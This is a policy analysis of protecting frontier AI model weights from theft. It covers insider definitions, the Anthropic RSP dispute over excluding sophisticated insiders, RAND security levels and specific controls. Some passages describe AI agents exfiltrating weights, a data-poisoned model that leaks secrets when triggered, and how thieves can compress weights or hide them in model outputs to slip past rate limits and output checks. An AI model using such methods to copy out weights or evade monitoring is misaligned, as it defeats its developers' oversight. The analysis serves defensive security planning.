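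AI belongs in this definition because developers now give models some of the access that they give staff. A coding agent in a training cluster may hold the same credentials as the engineer who started it. It could move weights out of the cluster on its own initiative or because an outsider has manipulated it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes one such manipulation, in which an attacker poisons training data so that the finished model sends out a company's research secrets when triggered. Background checks and the threat of prison do not work on a model, and thousands of copies can run at once. RAND's description of OC3 mentions only human insiders, so a developer that copies its Security Goal from RAND could leave out the AI insiders that the Code requires it to cover.

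Several groups of people can have an insider's access, and a goal that only mentions "employees" leaves most of them out.

Employees differ widely in what they can access. A salesperson may have a company laptop but no access to the weights, while a researcher may load them every day. Contractors can have the same accounts as employees, though another company hires, vets and pays them. A cloud partner's staff may have no account with the developer, but some of them can enter the server rooms or administer the software that the developer's systems run on.

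Compromised accounts are different because the person using the account is an outsider. Attackers often begin by tricking an employee into giving up a password, and RAND estimates that even amateurs have a 40% to 60% chance of succeeding. The intruder then has whatever access the employee had. A developer that plans for outside attackers must therefore plan for the misuse of its employees' accounts, even if it trusts every employee.

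RAND places insiders and criminal syndicates in the same class, OC3, because defending against either takes a comparable investment, but it adds that the necessary measures only partly overlap. A company could spend heavily on keeping hackers out while letting any of its 300 researchers copy the weights to a laptop, and its claim to withstand OC3 would then be true only for outside attackers. The Code's approach is better here because it makes the developer plan for outside attackers and insiders separately.

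### Anthropic's exclusion of "sophisticated insiders"

The word "insider" was central to a dispute over Anthropic's 2025 policy. Version 2.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May 2025. Its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Security Standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard covered hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing, as well as state programmes that specifically target Anthropic.

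A footnote then excluded many of the employees. Anthropic promised robust controls against "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process model weights. It put "sophisticated" insiders out of scope, along with any insider a state had compromised. A sophisticated insider was anyone, regardless of skill, who had persistent access to systems that process weights or could request temporary access.

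Anthropic (2026) calls the footnote a "minor revision" in its log of policy changes. According to the same log, the previous version expressly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The change was not minor, because it excluded the employees best placed to steal the weights. It came eight days before Anthropic announced that it was applying the ASL-3 standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4.

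The list mattered because Anthropic had to be able to stop every attacker on it to continue developing and deploying models. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy committed the company to pause both activities if it could not put the required protections in place in time.

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the company was probably in breach. Habryka (2025) reasoned that Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, but its weights were running in many ordinary data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a senior executive at one of those companies approved a theft, he argued, a team there could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines, for example by altering the access logs, and a competent team could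 then extract the weights. To him, none of the policy's exclusions seemed to apply, since the team would not work for a state and, on an ordinary reading, a partner's staff are not Anthropic's "insiders".

Habryka thought such a theft unlikely. He put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. He objected that Anthropic had promised something in its policy that it was not doing, though he did not call its arrangements especially reckless.

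Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed models, including partners' clouds, and that he could not discuss specific partners. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, replied that the May footnote put Habryka's scenario out of scope. He thought "insider" naturally covers people outside the company who have authorised access. He doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from partners or that their executives would approve such a theft. For models at this level of capability, he was mainly worried about individuals and small terrorist groups, and he thought the scenario added little to the risk from them.

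The two replies are compatible. Anthropic could apply the same controls everywhere without designing them to defeat a partner's own management. But Karnofsky's reading raised the question of how many people the exclusion covered. Habryka estimated 2,000 to 3,000, when readers of the policy had imagined 50 to 100. Karnofsky answered that he did not think thousands of people at partners had authorised access to the weights. The footnote, however, referred to access to "systems that process model weights", which a data-centre technician may have without permission to access the weights. Karnofsky later said he had been thinking of authorised access and did not know why the footnote used the broader wording. As he understood it, partner staff who could only reach the machines were in scope, and Anthropic was well protected against them.

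Habryka was right about the wording. An espionage team run by a cloud partner could be both a "corporate espionage team", which was in scope, and a group of "sophisticated insiders", which was not, and the policy had no rule for deciding which category applied. But neither side published the evidence needed to determine whether such a team could have taken the weights.

Anthropic's argument for leaving out strong attackers was also weaker for insiders than for states. The policy excluded targeted state programmes because Anthropic did not expect the model to meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That may be true of a state that already has weapons laboratories. But an employee who steals weights can sell them or post them online, and then the terrorist groups that worried Karnofsky would have them too.

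Habryka suggested three fixes, in order of preference: an explicit exception for major cloud providers, a different word for the excluded group, and a clear definition of "insider". Any of these would have made the policy's meaning clear. A Security Goal can go further by listing each group on its own line with a headcount, as in this example for Northmere, the fictional developer.

| Group | Number on 1 October 2026 | What Northmere intends to stop |
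|---|---|---|
| Employees and contractors who can load decrypted weights | 64 employees, 9 contractors | Any one of them taking a copy alone. Two or more working together are out of scope until March 2027. |
| All other employees and contractors | About 2,100 | Any of them taking a copy, alone or together |
| Cloud-partner staff who can enter the server rooms or administer the servers | About 1,400 | Any one of them taking a copy alone. An operation that the partner's senior management directs is out of scope. |
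| Outsiders using a stolen account | Any account | A group of OC3 strength, even if the account belongs to one of the 73 people in the first row |
| AI agents on systems that process weights | Up to 3,000 at once | Any agent, or several together, moving weights out |

One line of this table would have answered Habryka's question. The table also makes it easier to check whether the protections meet the goal. Northmere admitted in its encryption entry that anyone who controls an authorised server can read the weights, so encryption alone cannot achieve the goal in the first row.

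Anthropic replaced the 2025 policy with a rewritten version in February 2026, and the new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July. During the exchange with Habryka, Karnofsky said he had come to doubt the value of so much detail, because it is hard to know in advance which measures will make most sense. That is a fair objection to a policy that binds a company for years, but a much weaker one to a Model Report, which describes the protections around a particular model and which the developer has to update anyway.

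Signatories of the Code, which now include Anthropic, would also struggle to defend the 2025 exclusion in a Security Goal. Measure 6.1 requires the goal to include insider threats, and one of the glossary's examples is a senior member of the research team, who is likely to have the access that the footnote excluded.

### Whether to plan for states

The Code does not explicitly require a Security Goal to cover states. They are included only if they count as "other expected threat actors", and the glossary does not define "expected". The most capable developers would struggle to argue that they do not expect state attacks, since RAND estimates that each of the top cyber powers can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. A developer could still argue, as Anthropic did in 2025, that stealing its model would benefit a state too little to create an unacceptable risk.

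That argument gets weaker as models improve. A state with a biological weapons programme may learn little from a model's knowledge of biology, but it could use a model that is very good at hacking or AI research. States are also among those best able to use a stolen model, because they can pay for the hardware to run it and the staff to train it further. Stealing a model is cheap compared with developing one. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who led the RAND study, cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, both announced in 2023. The upper budget for an OC4 operation is 5% of the Gemini Ultra estimate.

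The absence of known state thefts is poor evidence that states are not trying. According to RAND, most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The main argument against requiring protection from states is that it may not be feasible. Attackers have breached American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft, despite their heavy investment in security. States can also use methods that RAND considers largely out of reach for criminals, such as getting an agent hired by the company or picking up signals that leak from its equipment. If the Code required every developer to claim protection against the strongest states, many would make the claim without being able to support it, and the AI Office would learn very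 little from the Security Goal.

Work on the strongest protections is at an early stage. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at frontier developers does not reach the level RAND pairs with OC5. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have published a first version of a standard for that level, which they describe as security that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority state operations. However, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that developers could already use proven technology to build highly secure facilities for running models. These facilities would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so they would not suit a chatbot with millions of users. RAND therefore recommends them for national security, emergency response and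 pilot projects.

Stronger security can require changes to how staff work as well as new equipment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied how to protect developers' research secrets, which are harder to contain than weights because staff remember them. At the two highest levels, they expect measures such as isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel to reshape how a company works. Protecting weights should disrupt daily work less, but a developer that accepts such limits when its rivals do not may still fall behind them.

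Some of these measures may also be impossible without a government's help. A private company cannot grant security clearances, and it usually knows less than an intelligence agency about who is planning to attack it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that existing data-centre standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on leaking signals, except for classified sites. IFP, an American think tank, wants defence and intelligence agencies to agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility.

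A government that helps a developer protect its weights could also try to take them. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign thief working in secret, and it warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power against organisations at home. A developer whose security goal names "state actors" should therefore say whether that includes its own government. The AI Office has particular reason to ask, since several of the Code's largest signatories, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, are American.

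These arguments support different answers for OC4 and OC5. Ordinary state operations (OC4) are frequent enough that the developers of the most capable models should include them in their goals and give dates for any protections they have not finished. A developer that does not yet claim protection against OC5 should say so and explain what it is doing about the protections that take longest to put in place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may eventually need the highest levels to start planning now for buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks, even if full protection is years away. Measure 6.1 does not require a developer to list the attackers it has left out, but without such a list the AI Office cannot tell whether the developer considered a state attack and accepted the risk or never considered one.

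## Security levels and what it means to reach one

A developer that has named the attackers it is defending against can use RAND's scale to state how well it is protected from them. The scale runs from SL1, which should withstand amateurs, to SL5, which should withstand the top-priority operations of the strongest states. Newspapers now apply a single level to whole companies, but "we are at SL3" can mean three different things, and the claim may be true in one sense but false in another.

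### How RAND built the scale

RAND (2024) began with the five attacker classes and then listed ways to steal weights, which it calls attack vectors. Most of them have been documented in real attacks. RAND also included a method if several experts knew of unpublicized uses, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely to work. The final list has 38 vectors in nine categories. They include familiar methods, such as exploiting unpatched software, as well as bribery, tampering with suppliers' products and, in the most extreme case, a military takeover of the building.

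RAND's experts then scored, from 1 to 5, how likely each class was to succeed with each vector. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, a 2 means 20% to 40%, and so on up to 80% to 100% for a 5. The table shows the scores for three of the vectors as percentages.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an extra, less secure copy | 20–40% | 20–40% | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
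| Bribing staff or winning their cooperation | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Reading secrets from side channels, such as radio signals that equipment leaks | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |

A thief can avoid the well-guarded weights by looking for a backup or test copy that somebody left in a less secure place. Even an amateur has a fair chance of success, probably because finding one can take more luck than skill.

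These percentages are expert judgements, because nobody has observed enough attempts to steal weights to measure how often each method works. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of scores. RAND therefore describes its figures as a "center of mass" of opinion, not as averages. It disregarded claims that documented attacks contradicted. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and the weaker attackers but disagreed much more about states, so the estimates are least reliable for the attackers that worry the leading developers most.

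A developer also cannot add up the scores to find its own chance of losing the weights. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several obstacles remain. Each score describes whichever member of a class is best at the method. The high OC3 score for bribery probably reflects criminal groups with money to spend, and it is a poor guide to how likely a lone disgruntled employee is to succeed.

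RAND used the scores mainly to sort protective measures into levels. A measure against an attack vector belongs in the lowest level whose attackers have more than a 20% chance of success using that vector. For example, side-channel attacks first exceed 20% at OC4, so protection against leaking signals first appears at SL4. RAND then revised the lists of measures over several rounds of consultation, without a strict formula.

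### The five levels

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | What RAND expects of it | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Can likely stop amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, encryption of weights on a "best effort" basis |
| SL2 | Can likely stop most opportunistic professionals | Weights only on servers, keys in a key management system, tracking of copies, mandatory outside reviews |
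| SL3 | Can likely stop criminal syndicates or insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, approval of sensitive actions by more than one person, an insider threat programme, two independent security layers |
| SL4 | Can likely stop most standard state operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | "Could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few permitted suppliers, eight independent layers |

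SL2 mostly consists of ordinary good practice applied everywhere. It does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. At SL3 the developer has to assume that an attacker may already be inside, or may know the system better than the people who built it. At SL4 the developer has to build its most critical protections into hardware instead of relying on software, and this may mean changing how its data centres work. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, and it defines even the level itself cautiously.

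RAND's experts broadly agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but not on those for the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also insisted on limiting access to the weights to the low tens of people, which others called unnecessary or impractical. A developer that claims SL4 is therefore relying on a list of measures that some of these experts considered excessive and others too weak.

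A security level applies to a single system, and one company can run several systems at different levels. RAND considered five settings: training, research, internal use, the public service, and copies that run on another organisation's premises. If a developer protects its training cluster to SL3 but its research machines only to SL2, a thief will target the research machines. A company-wide claim should therefore give the level of the least secure system that holds a full copy of the weights.

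### Separate levels for research secrets

A company can protect its weights well and still lose the knowledge of how to build them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same five attacker classes to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. For language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, improvements in these techniques halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival that stole a year's worth of improvements could therefore match a model's performance using roughly a third of the computing.

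The scale for these secrets runs from ISL1 to ISL5, and the original levels become WSL1 to WSL5 when the two scales appear together. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack vectors, some of which involve no hacking. For example, a researcher may give away a technique in a conference talk or a casual conversation. The central protection is compartmentalisation, which gives each person and each system only part of the knowledge and becomes stricter at each step from ISL2 to ISL5.

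An insight level builds on a weight level, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them. The two levels can differ. For example, a company might aim for WSL4 but only ISL2 if it thinks spies are more likely to target its weights than its insights. A report that claims "SL3" should therefore state which asset the level covers. Commitment 6 of the Code concerns models and their physical infrastructure, so a Model Report probably does not have to give an insight level.

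### From benchmarks to controls that someone can check

RAND did not write its 2024 lists for auditors, and said they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Some of the SL3 entries are hard to check, such as "security-minded hardware sourcing" and a security team with more capacity than at SL2. Two honest assessors could disagree about whether a company had done either.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, proposes 262 controls for that level. RAND adapted them from SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls. They address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. In the 2024 estimates, 29 vectors gave OC3 attackers more than a 20% chance of success, so RAND must have since changed its list, its estimates or its cut-off.

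RAND designed the controls for companies to introduce in stages over six to 12 months. A developer that started on the day of publication would finish between late February and late August 2027. This timeline may be optimistic. In May 2024, RAND (2024) named seven measures for developers to prioritise, including insider threat programmes, outside testing and reducing the number of people with access. It found that none was widely used and all were feasible within a year. Two and a half years later, according to press reports, two of the leading developers were still at or just below SL3.

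A control from the NIST catalogue is easier to test than an entry in the 2024 lists, but it often contains a blank for the organisation to fill in. The control on dual authorisation, for instance, requires two people to approve certain commands chosen by the organisation. An assessor can test it by trying one of those commands with a single approval. But a developer could list "deleting weights", leave out "copying weights", and pass the test with no added protection against theft. A report that cites such a control should include what the developer wrote in the blank.

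Thiergart and colleagues also build on SP 800-53 in their SL5 standard. They tell developers to focus dual authorisation on operations that involve the protected models or their encryption keys. When an operation involves weights, one of the two people must hold the highest of five internal clearance levels. The first version of the standard, from March 2026, covers only requirements that take years to prepare. They aim to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so that a developer could then activate it within six months of deciding to. The standard is mainly intended for a company close to automating its own AI research, whose models would be worth more for internal research than for sale to customers.

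The standard's physical requirements resemble those for handling top-secret material. All equipment that can reach protected information sits in "Red Zones", rooms that are shielded against leaking radio signals and have no windows unless safety codes require them. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times. Inside these zones, the systems that work directly with the weights form "Weight Enclaves", each within a single facility. Only a limited amount of data can leave an enclave over the network, and larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could rule out training one model across several sites, and they ask for ideas on how to avoid the problem.

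Hardware is the other slow part. The standard requires AI chips that keep the weights secret even if an attacker controls the computer around them or tampers with the chip itself. Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host computer's processor for part of this protection, and that chip makers' commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so an AI company has to approach the chip maker while the chip is still being designed.

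A developer could not show that it had reached SL5 by following this first version, which leaves out most of the ordinary controls for high-security systems. Later versions will cover those. The first version counts a misaligned model as a kind of insider but has no measures specifically for one. It also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) gives an economic reason why companies will need government help to reach SL5. Each extra layer of security costs more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to the rest of society, so the market will not provide enough of it.

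RAND's new framework covers SL3, and the standard by Thiergart and colleagues covers part of SL5. A developer aiming for SL4 still has to work mainly from the 2024 list.

NIST is also adapting its catalogue for AI, in a series of "overlays" that select and adjust controls for particular kinds of system. One overlay is for AI developers, and NIST intends it to connect the catalogue with the agency's existing advice on building models securely and limiting their misuse. In January, NIST (2026) planned to publish the first drafts by the third quarter of the fiscal year, which ended on 30 June, and to finish the whole series in 2027 if resources allowed. The first drafts were to be an overview and an overlay for predictive AI, such as software that forecasts equipment failures, with the developer overlay coming later. The project now seems to be behind schedule. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays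 for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a project page last updated on 20 October 2026, lists a concept paper and an outline but no draft overlay. (The project's name changed after an executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".)

The overlays may also start from too low a baseline. NIST's outline assumes the AI systems are "moderate impact", which in federal classification means that a breach would cause serious harm. The "high" category is for severe or catastrophic harm, and the theft of a model that can help build weapons belongs there. NIST has said it will revisit this assumption.

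### Three meanings of "we are at SL3"

A developer that claims SL3 may mean that it has the listed controls in place, which can be checked one by one. It may mean that an OC3 attacker would probably fail, which is how RAND defines the level. Or it may mean that an assessor judged it to be at SL3, in which case readers need to know who the assessor was and what the judgement was based on.

An attacker can succeed even when all the controls are in place. Suppose Northmere, the invented developer, has implemented all 262. One requires a second person to approve any transfer of weights out of the training cluster, and the software enforces this without exception. The approver gets about 40 requests a day, nearly all of them routine, and approves most within seconds. A disgruntled researcher asks to copy a model to an evaluation server that she secretly controls, and the approver grants the request.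 The control worked as designed, but the weights are now in the hands of a single insider, the kind of attacker that SL3 should stop.

RAND requires two independent security layers at SL3 so that one failure is not enough to expose the weights. Northmere's second layer might be software that flags unusual transfers, but this transfer looks like the 40 others that day. RAND also warns that an otherwise secure system can still lose its weights through an extra copy with weaker protection. Assessors can easily miss such a copy if they inspect only the places where the developer believes its weights are.

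A developer that keeps its weights on an isolated network might also defeat OC3 attackers without some of the listed measures. RAND expects some organisations to achieve the same goals in a slightly different way. Such a developer has a good claim to SL3 by RAND's definition even if it has only 230 of the 262 controls, but it should explain why the missing ones do not matter.

The most prominent recent claims about SL3 are assessors' judgements. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* summarises a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026, in which two unnamed people said that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security practices, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over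 China-Backed Hackers* (2026). *Closing the AI Security Gap* is slightly more favourable, calling the security of frontier companies "broadly equivalent" to SL3.

All three descriptions could fit the same facts. The press accounts do not name the assessors or specify whether they used the 2024 list, the 262 controls or a simulated attack. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports replies from Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of which included a security level. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed threats would take more investment, and OpenAI said that it used multiple layers of protection.

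"Just below SL3" is especially hard to interpret. A developer could be missing five minor controls, or it could have no working protection against its own researchers. Strictly speaking, a system that falls short of SL3 is at SL2, which does not cover insiders at all. The developer should list the missing controls, because they matter more than the distance from SL3.

Northmere could avoid the ambiguity by making three separate statements. It could write that on 1 October 2026 it had 249 of the 262 controls in place everywhere it stores or runs weights, and name the other 13. It could estimate the chance of an OC3 operation succeeding within a year at about 15% and give its reasons, and a reader who distrusts that estimate could still use the other two statements. It could also name the outside firm that reviewed these claims and say which systems the firm was allowed to test.

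### Appendix 4 of the Code and RAND's SL3 list

The Code does not require any level on RAND's scale, but the 25 objectives in its Appendix 4 overlap heavily with the 2024 benchmark for SL3. Both include encryption, records of where copies are, hardened interfaces and staged attacks by testers. The table shows where they differ and counts the SL1 and SL2 measures as part of SL3.

| Subject | Appendix 4 | RAND's 2024 list for SL3 |
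|---|---|---|
| A model that copies itself out | Sandboxes around models | No specific measure |
| Tampering with the model | Checks of training data for signs of tampering | Outside the study's scope, which is theft |
| Weights while a processor is using them | Confidential computing, "as appropriate" | Not required until SL4 |
| Outside testers | An independent review only if internal expertise is inadequate | Mandatory outside reviews, plus a well-funded elite external team that can see the design and code |
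| Suppliers | No listed measure | An inventory of software, and supply chain security that matches the developer's own |
| Approval of sensitive actions | No requirement for a second person | Approval by more than one person |
| Backup if one protection fails | No set number of layers | Two independent security layers |

RAND's list is stronger against attackers in its OC3 class, particularly because it includes outside testing of the defences and does not rely on any single protection. Appendix 4 is broader because it includes sandboxes and checks on training data. These address threats that seemed more remote in 2024 than they do now that AI agents work inside developers' own systems. RAND's 262 controls may close some of these gaps.

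A developer could therefore satisfy Appendix 4 without reaching SL3, or implement everything on RAND's list and still fall short of the Code. Northmere's key storage, for example, is sound and fits RAND's SL2 entry on encryption, but it differs from the measure in Appendix 4. A signatory that cites SL3 in its Model Report should match each of the 25 objectives to the controls that achieve it. The AI Office could then concentrate on the objectives that have no matching controls.

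## How the main protections work and what evidence each leaves

Appendix 4.1 of the Code lists measures that any careful company takes, such as a second factor at login, email filters, rules on portable drives and regular software updates. They matter because an intruder often starts with an ordinary office account and works towards the weights from there. A report can cover them with a few numbers, such as the share of accounts with a second factor and the time the company takes to install urgent fixes. The longest time for any machine is more informative than the average, since an attacker needs only one machine that nobody has updated. Appendices 4.2 to 4.4 deal with the weights and with the people, programs and models that might take them, and evidence about those protections is harder to produce.

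### Finding every copy

In Appendix 4.2, Samwald and colleagues start with a registry of every device and location that stores weights. The other protections depend on this registry because a developer won't encrypt or guard a copy it has forgotten, but the registry itself doesn't block anything. The developer must also control access to those devices and set up alerts for copying to devices it does not manage, such as a researcher's own laptop.

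The registry misses any copy that somebody makes without recording it, and the September scan at Northmere, the invented developer, did not close this gap. To find such copies, Northmere would have to search all its storage for files large enough to hold weights and compare the results with the registry. Suppose the search finds 419 locations instead of the 412 in the registry. The seven extra locations would be the most useful fact in the entry, and the report should explain who made those copies and how long they existed. Even this search could miss a copy that was compressed or split into many small files.

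A watermark does not prevent theft, but it could link a leaked copy of the weights to its entry in the registry. It is a hidden pattern in the weights that encodes when and where the copy originated. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested one that took a tenth of a second to add to one layer of a small model and was still readable after further training. The paper did not test it against a thief who tries to remove it. The Code does not list watermarks.

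### Encryption in storage, in transit and in use

Northmere's encryption entry covered stored weights. The Code also calls for encryption while weights travel between machines, which protects them from interception. A developer might encrypt traffic between data centres but not inside them, so the report should state which connections are encrypted.

A server has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model at a useful speed. The Code allows decryption only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Companies can easily break this rule by accident. When a program crashes, for example, the operating system may save the program's memory to a file on disk so that engineers can find the fault, and that file can contain decrypted weights. A developer can test for this by crashing a server on purpose and then searching its disks.

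While the decrypted weights are in memory, anyone who administers the server can normally read them. Confidential computing can prevent this by having the processor keep the weights in a protected area of memory that even the server's operating system cannot read. It is most useful in a partner's data centre, where the administrators do not work for the developer.

The developer still has to confirm that a remote server has this protection switched on, which it does through attestation. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the software loaded on the server, and the fingerprint changes if anyone alters that software. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that its manufacturer built in. The server sends the signed fingerprint to the developer's key system, which releases the key that decrypts the weights only if the signature is valid and the fingerprint is on a list of approved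 ones.

Attestation would address a weakness at Northmere, whose key system gave a key to a retired server without checking what software it was running. But attestation only confirms that a server has loaded approved software, so the fingerprint still matches if that software has a flaw that lets an intruder read the weights. Someone who extracts the secret key from a chip can also sign false fingerprints. Thiergart and colleagues found that chip makers' commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, so the technology may not stop a technician who tampers with the hardware.

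A developer could buy chips with this feature but still release keys without requiring it. The report should therefore give the share of servers that cannot obtain a key without attestation. A good test is to change one component of an approved server's software and see whether the server can still obtain a key.

### Access, approval and vetting

Appendix 4.3 limits which people and programs can reach the weights. The developer must authorise each one explicitly, enforce this with multi-factor authentication, and check the list at least every six months. An engineer who changes teams in January could therefore keep access until July. A report can show how well the developer maintains the list by giving the number of accounts before and after the last check. If the check reduced the number from 300 to 240, 60 accounts had access they did not need, some perhaps for months.

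Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. It gives no figures, so readers cannot tell how large the reduction was.

Access logs help a developer notice a theft and work out afterwards what the thief took. They are of little use if the thief can edit them or switch them off. Logging can also stop by mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that stopped the filters from blocking anything and the company from recording the conversations the filters flagged. Those contractors used running models and did not have the weights, but a similar mistake could affect the logs for weight storage. A tester can check that these logs work by opening a weight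 file at a known time and looking for the entry.

Two-person approval goes beyond Appendix 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how an employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key and gives a reason. A second person must authorise the request at that time, and the permission expires automatically. An attacker who takes over one employee's account therefore still needs a second person's authorisation.

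This protection fails if the two people collude, if the approver agrees to everything, or if an administrator can bypass the approval software. A developer that approved all 9,000 requests last year may have approvers who do not read them, and it can test this by submitting requests they should refuse. The report should give the result of that test and the number of bypasses, since most companies have some and the reader needs to know how many. In 2025, Anthropic listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among its remaining work.

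Physical security stops people from removing a disk or plugging in a device that copies data. The Code restricts entry to staff who need it and requires regular inspections for unauthorised people and devices. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, RAND, 2026) recommends badges, guards and surveillance. Badge records show whose badge opened the door, but not who followed that person in. Inspectors can recognise an extra device only if they know exactly what equipment belongs in the room, which is harder to know when a cloud partner owns the building. The developer could hide a harmless device in a server room and report how long inspectors took to find it.

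The Code also requires background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control access to them. A check can uncover a false employment history or a fraud conviction, but it cannot predict whether someone will later accept a bribe. The report should state how many people have access, how many of them the developer has checked, when the oldest check was done, and who did the checking.

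Who does the vetting matters because companies often delegate it. According to The Next Web, outside vendors vetted the roughly 50,000 people who could use Anthropic's models without the bioweapon filters. Anthropic acknowledged in its report that many of those vendors could not have screened out even the lower of its categories of dangerous user. If a developer hires people with access to weights through a similar vendor, the statement "all contractors pass a background check" could be true but give little assurance that dangerous people were screened out.

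### How output rate limits slow a theft

A thief who gets past the other protections still has to transfer a very large file. The developer can slow the transfer by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. The limit alone does not stop the theft, but it gives the developer time to notice it and cut the connection.

The time needed to steal a model's weights is the file size divided by the total transfer speed. At 10 megabytes a second, a one-terabyte model (a trillion weights at one byte each) takes 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. At 100 kilobytes a second, it takes 116 days, but a thief who can use twenty such channels at once needs less than six days.

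Compression shortens these times. Brown and colleagues estimate that a thief could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100. A thief can compress a model more than a company would, because the thief doesn't need the compressed copy to run fast and can repair the damage with further training. The estimate assumes two bytes per weight, so a model stored at one byte per weight would shrink by a factor of 8 to 50.

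| Route out | 1 TB, uncompressed | 125 GB, compressed 8 times | 20 GB, compressed 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel at 10 MB a second | 28 hours | 3.5 hours | 33 minutes |
| One channel at 100 kB a second | 116 days | 14 days | 2.3 days |
| Twenty channels at 100 kB a second | 5.8 days | 17 hours | 2.8 hours |

The last column is speculative because Brown and colleagues repaired and tested only small models. One with 1.5 billion weights lost 1.6 percentage points on a standard knowledge test after they compressed it to about 1.15 bits per weight. A model with 7 billion weights, which they repaired with much less training, lost five points at about three bits per weight. They found signs that larger models compress more easily, but they did not show that a frontier model would still work well at a fiftieth of its size. A cautious developer would base its calculations on the middle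 column and also report the last.

The number of channels can matter even more. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For the one-terabyte model, that is 100 megabytes per server, which takes 17 minutes at 100 kilobytes a second. If a developer reports only that it limits each server to 100 kilobytes a second, a theft could therefore take 116 days through one server or 17 minutes through 10,000. The developer needs a limit on the total leaving all its servers, and the report should state that limit.

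The limit on outgoing data cannot be zero, because customers must receive their answers. A thief who controls the servers can hide pieces of the weights in those answers. Rinberg and colleagues propose checking answers on separate, trusted machines. Given the same request and random numbers, a model should produce almost the same text, so an altered answer stands out. In tests on a model with 30 billion weights, this check left less than 0.5% of the traffic usable for hidden data. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

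A developer can also make the answers smaller, which allows a lower daily limit on outgoing data. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, had a model rewrite its answers concisely and then compressed them to about 3% of their original size. At that ratio, a terabyte of daily answers would fit into 30 gigabytes. With a limit of 30 gigabytes a day, copying out an uncompressed one-terabyte model would take at least 33 days. The drawback is that customers receive a shortened version of the answer.

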